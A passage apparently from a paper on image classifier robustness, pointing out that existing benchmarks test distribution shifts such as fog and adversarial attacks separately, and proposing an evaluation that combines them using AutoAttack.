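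CNS-Bench compares architectures, sizes and kinds of pre-training, so it doesn't show how a bottleneck or a split representation would do on the same shifts. It also contains no attacks. Fischer and Alemi, Zhu and colleagues, and Jeong and colleagues all tested both shifts and attacks, but in separate experiments. Their results therefore can't show how well an invariant classifier would do on foggy images that have also been attacked. If a network correctly classifies 80% of foggy images and withstands attacks on 35% of clear ones, its robust accuracy in fog could be anywhere from zero to 80%. To measure it, researchers would have to run AutoAttack on the foggy images, and attack an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one in the same way for comparison.
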